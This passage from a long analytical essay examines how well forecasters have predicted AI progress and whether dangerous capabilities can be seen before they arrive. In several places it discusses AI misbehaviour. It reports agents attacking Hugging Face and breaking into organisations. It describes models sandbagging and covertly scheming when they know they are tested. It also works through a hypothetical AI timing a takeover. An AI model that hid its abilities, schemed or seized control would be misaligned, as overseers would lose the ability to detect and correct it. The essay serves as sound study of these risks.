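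The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all new technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This is some of the best evidence for extrapolation, although the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

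A different group did much better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Most were recruited through X and an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
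|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model raised three of the starting scores around the time of the survey, including FrontierMath's from 2% to 24%. Even so, the errors went in both directions, unlike in the earlier contests. The respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

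The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel has been closer to the older pattern. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could really solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one model does so is higher when several companies' models are tested.

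In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast the time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a starting point of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

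The experts' figure of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. The panellists seem to have extended the old trend after it had sped up, though they may have reached their figure some other way. Extending a trend beats most people's judgement, but the forecaster still has to choose which period of the trend to use.

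### Scenarios

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. Some events came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years early. Alexander is a friendly judge, since he later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. People also might have forgotten the forecast if it had been wrong.

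The AI Futures Project also graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), it estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
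| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, among US companies |

The group got 65% by averaging whole categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The grade for the time horizon depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's measurements were on pace with a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only two-thirds of the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

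By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. They had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. AI had gained 2.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 13 predicted in the scenario, so dropping that result would by itself have raised the average. They disclosed the change and also recorded large misses: a survey showed no rise in the share of the public naming AI-related issues as the country's most important problem, and China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described. They estimated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace.

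The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research is the hardest to grade. *AI 2027* predicted a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. In February, progress looked far behind that forecast, but a co-author explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had changed its estimate of the starting level. *AI 2027* came out before METR reported that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Based on the speed-up of 1.7 that the group drew from METR's report in November, the forecast looks fairly good, though it had seemed to be one of the worst.

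Such grades measure the speed of progress, but the scenario's warning is about alignment. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade the alignment claims until something goes badly wrong. *AI 2027* was also never a complete forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true.

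Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard with the same main title marks that claim as open and the essay's prediction of a later intelligence explosion as pending.

### Biological anchors

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence of how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. He found very little, because most old forecasts were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is a useful exception. The date it forecasts is decades away, but Cotra gave her inputs as numbers that we can check now.

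Cotra wanted to know when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computing a human brain does and how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computing, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

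Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, so Ajeya Cotra averaged several guesses, which she called anchors. One was all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, nearly all of it by nematode worms. Her forecast for the arrival of transformative AI centred on the 2050s.

That date now looks too late to most forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra predicted fairly well how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew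 10.7-fold.

To see how much this matters, take the gap of roughly twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander mentions. At a yearly growth factor *g*, closing it takes

12 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years. At the faster rate, a thousandfold mistake about how much computing AGI needs would shift the date by only three years. Cotra's full model is more complicated than this calculation. When Crox put the measured growth into a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. The date therefore depended far more on the growth rate than on the threshold for AGI, as it does in the arithmetic for time horizons.

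Cotra said she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was one study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not work directly on a task that nobody had yet achieved. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image-recognition task in her main source had become easy.

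Her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for some important inputs. I take this more as support for Ord's wide intervals than as a reason to stop forecasting.

Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's whole forecasting method in 2021. He argued that the amount of computing brains do is no guide to how much a machine needs, and that researchers would find new techniques long before more computing power alone would be enough in the 2050s. Alexander thinks that no new technique has yet made Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

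*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that there has been such a change, since models now improve by computing for longer before they answer. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that this change gave about two years of progress almost free, but that running the models soon costs more than hiring people. Yudkowsky's critique has held up better than Cotra's date, but he gave no probability distribution to score against hers.

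Social pressure may also have contributed to the error, though outsiders cannot settle whether it did. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that such pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer, and that she would have adjusted something else if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had only one suitable study to work from. The commenter replied that when Cotra later moved her date earlier, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

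### Dates for AGI

The deadlines for a few AGI forecasts have already passed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin also wrongly predicted that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, and offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proved theorems as well as he did.

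These failures are weak evidence about the skill of forecasters in general, because until AGI arrives, any forecast of its date that comes due will have been too early. A correct prediction of 2032 can't be confirmed in 2026, so the record would consist entirely of failures even if most forecasters were excellent.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. This pattern suggests that people were picking dates a comfortable distance away, though it doesn't prove that later forecasters do the same.

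The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022, their combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023, with 2,778 respondents, that date was 2047. But when AI Impacts asked in 2023 about every *occupation* instead of every task, the even-chance date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

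*The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that the 2022 respondents also expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT, released a few months later, could write one.

On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around the middle of the century in 2021 to the early 2030s in 2023. It was about 2031 at the end of 2024, then moved to 2033 and back to 2032 over the next fifteen months. One should expect the median to move somewhat later as time passes without AGI. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any moment, each year without it would push the median back by a year.

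The median date moved two decades earlier between 2021 and 2023. This is harder to excuse, because forecasters who had already taken account of the evidence should not change their estimates that much in two years unless something very surprising happens. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have been that surprising. Either way, the shift shows that the median was unstable, but not whether the old or the new date was more accurate.

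Better questions can make such forecasts easier to score. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) requires each prediction to name an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. By the report's own grading, two of its ten forecasts from 2025 were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses.

### Forecasts of danger

We cannot judge whom to believe about danger by their accuracy on short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected it later.

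That survey contains the closest thing to a scored forecast of a danger threshold. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and survey respondents forecast whether each rating would rise during 2025.

| Area | Change | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
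| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |

A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared errors, so lower is better. The three with answers score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the largest error, which was about the high rating, is still informative. AI could reach that rating either by helping experts invent truly new biological threats or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters doubted that it would do either. They seem to have been right about the experts, but they were wrong about people with basic training.

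The fourth question has no answer because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Forecasters were predicting what ratings a company would declare, on a scale the company could change, and none of these ratings marked a point of no return. Nobody has scored a forecast of a danger threshold that marks such a point. If developers can cross one without noticing, a forecast could come true without anyone knowing to score it.

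## Whether dangerous capabilities can be seen before they arrive

Planners could manage without a date if there were clear signs that AI was approaching a danger threshold. Whether such signs will appear depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. Yudkowsky has argued about this at length with Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

Christiano expects AI to change the world through growth that people can follow on a graph, even if that growth ends in disaster. He would find it bizarre if a company spent $1 billion on an AI that earned $100 billion a year, and more bizarre if it spent $100 million on one that took over the world. Yudkowsky expects progress to look ordinary until shortly before the end. He asked whether the first humans weren't an example of the kind of jump Christiano would find bizarre.

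Christiano wanted to settle the matter by betting. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky thinks technology often jumps, Yudkowsky should also expect more surprises than other people do in machine translation, chatbots or company profits. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would make predictions for the next few years by extending straight trend lines while they could. He complained that after something has happened, someone can always find a graph on which it followed a straight line. Christiano answered that people could choose the graphs beforehand, and that someone who expects smooth progress should think each graph more likely to stay straight than someone who expects jumps would.

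Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first said less than 4% and later settled on about 8%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had given the correct outcome two to four times as much probability as Christiano had. This is modest evidence, and it is more about how fast AI improves than how smoothly, because AI could have improved quickly at mathematics without a sudden jump.

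Smooth progress may not leave much time either. In 2023 Tom Davidson used a model with no sudden jump to estimate that AI would need only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

### Steady gains and sudden results

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional story about an AI called Sable, which takes over by combining abilities such as escaping its developer's control, designing viruses and persuading people. Critics objected that progress has been gradual, so people would see these abilities coming. Defenders of the story answer that even if an AI's ability grows steadily, its chance of outwitting people can rise quickly. If an AI gained one IQ point a day, it would go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a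 fairly short period.

The defenders also doubt that one ability lagging behind the rest would help much. Researchers could study the other abilities in the meantime, but these would keep improving and be stronger by the time the last one arrived.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, points out that engineers improved engines for about two centuries before 90% of America's horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. But the fall in the number of horses shows when people switched to engines, which may have been long after engines became good enough to replace horses.

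Jones's other example is chess, where he says programs have gained about 50 rating points a year. In his account, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90%. We can check this with the Elo system, which predicts results from players' ratings. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

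where a draw counts as half a win. The expected score is 10% for a player 382 points behind and 90% for one 382 points ahead. Going from one to the other therefore takes about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. That is hardly sudden.

The actual ratings support the same conclusion. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tested programs against one another for decades and adjusted its ratings in 2000 using games against people. The table shows the expected score of a grandmaster with a constant rating of 2600 against the best program on the association's list.

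| End of year | Best program's rating | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2027 | 96% |
| 1993 | 2235 | 89% |
| 1997 | 2418 | 74% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 49% |
| 2004 | 2800 | 24% |
| 2007 | 2935 | 13% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 2% |

The change from 90% to 10% took about 15 years, and the contest was already even by 2000. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the largest jump between 1984 and 2018 was worth four years of normal progress. It happened in 2008 and came partly from faster hardware that the association introduced at the same time. Programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

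Chess computers' ratings showed years in advance that they were approaching the world champion's level, but someone who followed only the champion's matches would have missed this. Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and won every game. He beat Deep Blue by four points to two in 1996, then lost to an upgraded version a year later.

General AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* notes that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles. A very rough calculation suggests that human brains gain about 300 points each time their size doubles. If AI improved as brains do, it would cover the 763 points in two or three doublings instead of 13 to 25. But AI Impacts points out that if many separate skills each pass through the human range gradually, and at different times, overall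 ability probably won't change much more suddenly than the skills do.

### How much notice reliability gives

Programming is a better example of sudden change. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was somewhat useful to programmers. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 could do so much of their work that many people felt something fundamental had changed. Yet nothing suggests that Anthropic used a radically new method.

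METR first estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% chance only on tasks that take them 27 minutes. The first time horizon is 10.7 times the second, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, AI that succeeds half the time at some kind of task would need about another 14 months to succeed four times in five.

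METR's curve for the model (*β* ≈ 0.58) extends this to other success rates. The table assumes that later models' curves have the same shape and that the horizon keeps doubling every four months.

| Success rate on one kind of task | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 52 months before it reaches 50% |
| 10% | 22 months before |
| 80% | 14 months after |
| 90% | 22 months after |
| 99% | 45 months after |

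By this estimate, AI takes more than three and a half years to go from 10% to 90%. That is much faster than in chess, but a developer who tested regularly would still have plenty of notice.

The AI can become useful much faster than it becomes reliable. On the same curve, a 50% success rate would rise to about 71% over the nine months between the two Claude models. Suppose a programmer saves eight hours when the AI gets a task right but loses eight hours finding and undoing its mistakes when it doesn't. The AI then saves nothing on average at 50% success but more than three hours per task at 71%, which gives the programmer good reason to start using it for everything.

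A fairly small improvement in AI could cross a danger threshold if AI had to be worth using before it did serious harm. After such an improvement, a company might hand its research over to AI, or a criminal might abandon older tools for it. Measurements would still show the improvement coming, but people would need to know how reliable AI must be before it is worth using for these purposes.

### When one success is enough

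Some kinds of harm don't require a reliable AI. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an AI succeeds on average only once in 200 tries, a tester who makes ten tries will probably see no successes, but an attacker who makes 1,000 will almost certainly succeed at least once.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 1,000 tries |
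|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 99% |

Taken literally, the reliability curve implies that AI will succeed at a task 0.5% of the time more than four years before it succeeds half the time. The curve may be badly wrong at such low success rates. Even so, someone who waits for AI to become good at a dangerous task may wait too long, because rare successes could already do harm.

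The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which they often aren't. As METR found with GPT-5, a model may fail the same task every time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI lacks a skill the attack requires, and that if it has the skill it succeeds in 5% of tries. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is only about 10%.

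Repeated attempts also have to take little time and effort and few materials, and failures mustn't alert anyone. An attacker who can practise privately on a copy of some software may meet both conditions. Someone trying to grow a pathogen in a laboratory probably can't, because each attempt takes time, materials and skill.

Developers can partly account for rare successes. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of many requests was to produce a harmful answer, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more requests. This let them predict some kinds of bad behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. But someone has to specify the behaviour first, so the method can't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

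### Whether abilities emerge abruptly

Researchers have also argued about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored barely above chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

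Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in AI ability come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten independent parts and the AI gets credit only when all ten are right, its score is its accuracy on one part raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all ten are right |
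|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the first column rises steadily, the second stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

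The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety, because an attack that requires ten steps fails if a model can complete only nine. Sudden jumps in that score therefore matter, even though people sometimes conclude that emergence was an illusion. Testers can often see a jump coming if they measure progress on the individual steps.

Later research gives only limited support for predicting particular abilities this way. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on whether smaller models' scores on a task predict larger models' scores, and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. An overall index such as Epoch's can therefore rise smoothly while scores on particular tasks change unpredictably, and a danger threshold may depend on a particular task.

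A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows both the value and the limits of measuring the parts of a dangerous capability. It measures how far AI models get through a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. One leading model completed 16 steps on average, and the next completed the whole attack. Comparing the first model's average with the second's success at reaching the end may overstate the improvement.

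Suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that averages 16 steps must then succeed at about 95% of the steps it tries, and it would complete the whole attack in about 22% of attempts. If it succeeded at 98% of steps, it would complete the attack in 52% of attempts. So a small improvement on each step could account for a large change in the result.

The steps probably aren't equally hard, though. A model could also average 16 steps by getting stuck at step 17 every time, and a single new skill might then take it to the end. A record of where each attempt stopped would distinguish these cases, which the average can't do. Someone who checked only whether the earlier model finished would have missed how far it got.

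### Whether weaker systems would fail first

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks continuous progress gives people more than one chance to get safety right. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* he predicts that misaligned AI would cause accidents and growing harm well before it could kill everyone. In cybersecurity, for example, he expects substantial gaps between AI matching a top expert of 2025, AI matching a top hacking team, and AI matching the most capable governments. He expects defenders to have better AI at each stage too.

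Barak finds it hard to believe that misaligned AIs would hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. His view is supported by the number of chances for a mistake, since companies release many models and run many copies of each. If a scheming model revealed its aims in 0.5% of conversations, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 independent conversations, though someone would still have to recognise it.

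In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one reply was that people can learn only from failures they survive. Even if AI improves gradually, whatever makes an AI safe before it can take over must still work once it can, when nobody can test it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague, Bob, the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he would make a good dictator of the country, but Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. Barak answered that there would be many Bobs, with real jobs and steadily growing responsibilities, and that some would misbehave along the way.

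A reader offered an example of how dangerous capabilities might go unseen until they arrive. Suppose an AI's chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it estimates that chance at 23%. Everything looks fine for 22 days. A careful company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its chance of success is 18%. But if the AI waits until it is 99% sure, the same trick leads it to try when its chance of success is 94%.

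The example assumes one patient AI that cares only about taking over. Barak thinks that AIs with hidden aims would pursue other things too, and that some would get caught because many copies would be making the same calculation. Another reader worried that AIs might instead learn to hide reliably long before they could take over. Researchers could then study only the less skilled schemers, which may differ in important ways from those that go undetected.

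So Barak's argument seems strongest for AIs that are careless, impatient or divided among themselves. He also admits that people might explain the failures away, in which case humanity would have had many shots and missed them all. A critic replied that this is already happening, because developers patch each failure without fixing the underlying problem.

The incidents of 2026 support both of them. AI agents caused real harm long before they could threaten everyone, as Barak predicted, but developers didn't always notice first. According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during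 badly configured tests, as far back as April.

A delay from April to the end of July is nearly as long as the time horizon takes to double. By the time the public learned what the older models had done, developers could have been training much more capable ones. These incidents left evidence that investigators could find afterwards, but a successful attempt at manipulation might leave much less.

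### What tests cannot rule out

A test can show that an AI is able to do something, but showing that it can't is much harder, partly because an AI that rarely succeeds may fail every try by chance. To be 95% confident that an AI succeeds less than once in 200 tries, a tester needs about 600 independent tries with no successes. Few testers could run that many on a task that takes the AI hours and needs an expert to judge the result.

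Even 600 failures would be evidence only about the AI as the tester used it. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Testers can write better instructions, give the model tools, let it work for longer or train it further on the task. An evaluator who had run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the weaker of the two software set-ups would have badly underestimated it.

Developers rarely spend long exploring what a model can do, because a better one usually arrives within months. Some researchers think nobody has fully explored a leading model since Google's BERT, a 2018 language model that thousands of people studied for years. Someone might claim that today's best AI could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team spent four years adapting it, using a tenth of the computing power that went into its initial training. Most people who worry about AI would probably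 say this is false, but they have no direct way to prove it. Trends and smaller experiments could make some answers much more likely than others, but they can't set a firm upper limit on what the model could do.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to mention that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks it is not being tested.

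An AI that recognised a test could also hide its abilities. If it wanted to seem harmless, it could deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks, and its score would be misleadingly low when testers most needed a warning. Further training on the task might reveal the hidden ability, but testers would first need to suspect it existed.

Tests that involve people have limits too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling those involved in making a virus. Some could use AI and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, so AI gave no significant help.

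This is better evidence than a written exam because people had to do the work with their hands. It gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the need for practical skill hinders attackers. But those percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other. A further analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. The data are therefore consistent with any effect from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

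The trial also took place in mid-2025, with the models available then. By the time researchers had recruited the volunteers, run the experiment and published the results, developers had released several newer generations of AI, and the trial provides little evidence about those. OpenAI raised its rating for biological risk in 2025. A developer can do this when it cannot rule out that its model would help a novice, even if it has not shown that the model does.

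## How to plan when the threshold's position is unknown

Some people who think nobody knows where the danger thresholds are conclude that developers should carry on, and others conclude that they should stop.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen argues for continuing to develop AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He points out that nobody at the start of printing foresaw its effects, which included the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks people are no better at foreseeing what AI will do, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also suspects that arguing about the future makes people gloomy, because it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how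 a transformed society would hold together.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to say we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He says people used to reason this way about timelines, though an event whose date is completely unknown sometimes turns out to be close. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, of which killing everyone is only one. That would not make the risk 1%, because the items on the list need not be equally likely.

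History doesn't supply an obvious number either. One could say that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander answers that one could equally count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species arose among our ancestors and say that it wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The record of inventions has a further weakness, since any civilisation that can look back on its inventions will find that none of them killed everyone, however dangerous they were.

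Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This can't be a general rule, because a person who knew nothing about the starship would have to give 50% each to the aliens killing us, studying us and ignoring us, which adds up to 150%. His own 33% estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction came from thinking about AI, not from this rule.

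Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander doesn't include among his three attempts to find the strongest version. Cowen thinks that American dominance may be ending and that the long period without radical technological change certainly is, so refusing AI would not preserve the world as it was. Both futures are uncertain, but the one with AI at least offers large benefits and help with other dangers. Cowen adds that waiting could let China take the lead, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

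Cowen is right that a planner has to compare going ahead with the alternatives. But if we are radically uncertain about both futures, uncertainty favours neither. What tips the balance for Cowen is his expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make. Alexander's reply doesn't show that developers should stop, but it does show that they can't treat ignorance of a risk as a reason to think it small. (Cowen doesn't ignore the risk altogether, and has funded some research on alignment.)

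### What a safe record shows

Developers have released increasingly capable models for years without a catastrophe. Whether this should reassure anyone depends on what they believed beforehand.

Suppose the danger threshold is equally likely to lie at any one of the next ten steps in AI development. The first step has a 10% chance of crossing it. If nothing happens, nine possible places remain, so the next step has an 11% chance, the one after that 12.5%, and the tenth is certain to cross it. After *k* safe steps, the risk of the next one is

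1 / (10 − *k*).

Now suppose instead that every step carries the same risk, but nobody knows what that risk is, and any value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving *k* steps is then 1/(*k* + 1), and the risk of the next step is

1 / (*k* + 2).

It falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, because each safe step is evidence that the unknown risk is low.

| Safe steps so far | Risk of the next step if the threshold is at one of ten places | Risk of the next step if every step has the same unknown risk |
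|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 11% |
| 9 | 100% | 9% |

After four safe steps, two people who each started from one of these assumptions would assign exactly the same risk to the fifth, but one would think the danger was growing and the other would think it was shrinking.

More safe steps would not necessarily show which of the two assumptions is right. Suppose a planner starts with even odds on them. Both give a one in ten chance of nine safe steps in a row, so after nine safe steps she is back at even odds. The tenth step is certain to cross the threshold under one assumption and has a 9% risk of crossing it under the other.

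A planner has to decide on grounds other than the safety record which assumption about risk fits AI better. Running the same model for another month on the same kind of work is like repeating a step with an unknown risk, so a long safe record is good evidence of safety. Training a model more capable than any before it is more like walking towards a threshold at an unknown distance, so past safety shows only that the threshold wasn't in the part already covered.

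The rising risk depends on assuming that the threshold lies within ten steps. If there is an even chance that it is further away or doesn't exist, the risk starts at 5% and reaches only 9% by the tenth step. Both calculations also assume that people would notice if they crossed the threshold.

### Why it is hard to stop together

A developer who decided to stop would still need the others to stop. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where countries must share the cost of staying below a tipping point whose position is uncertain. In experiments published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when people didn't know where the threshold was.

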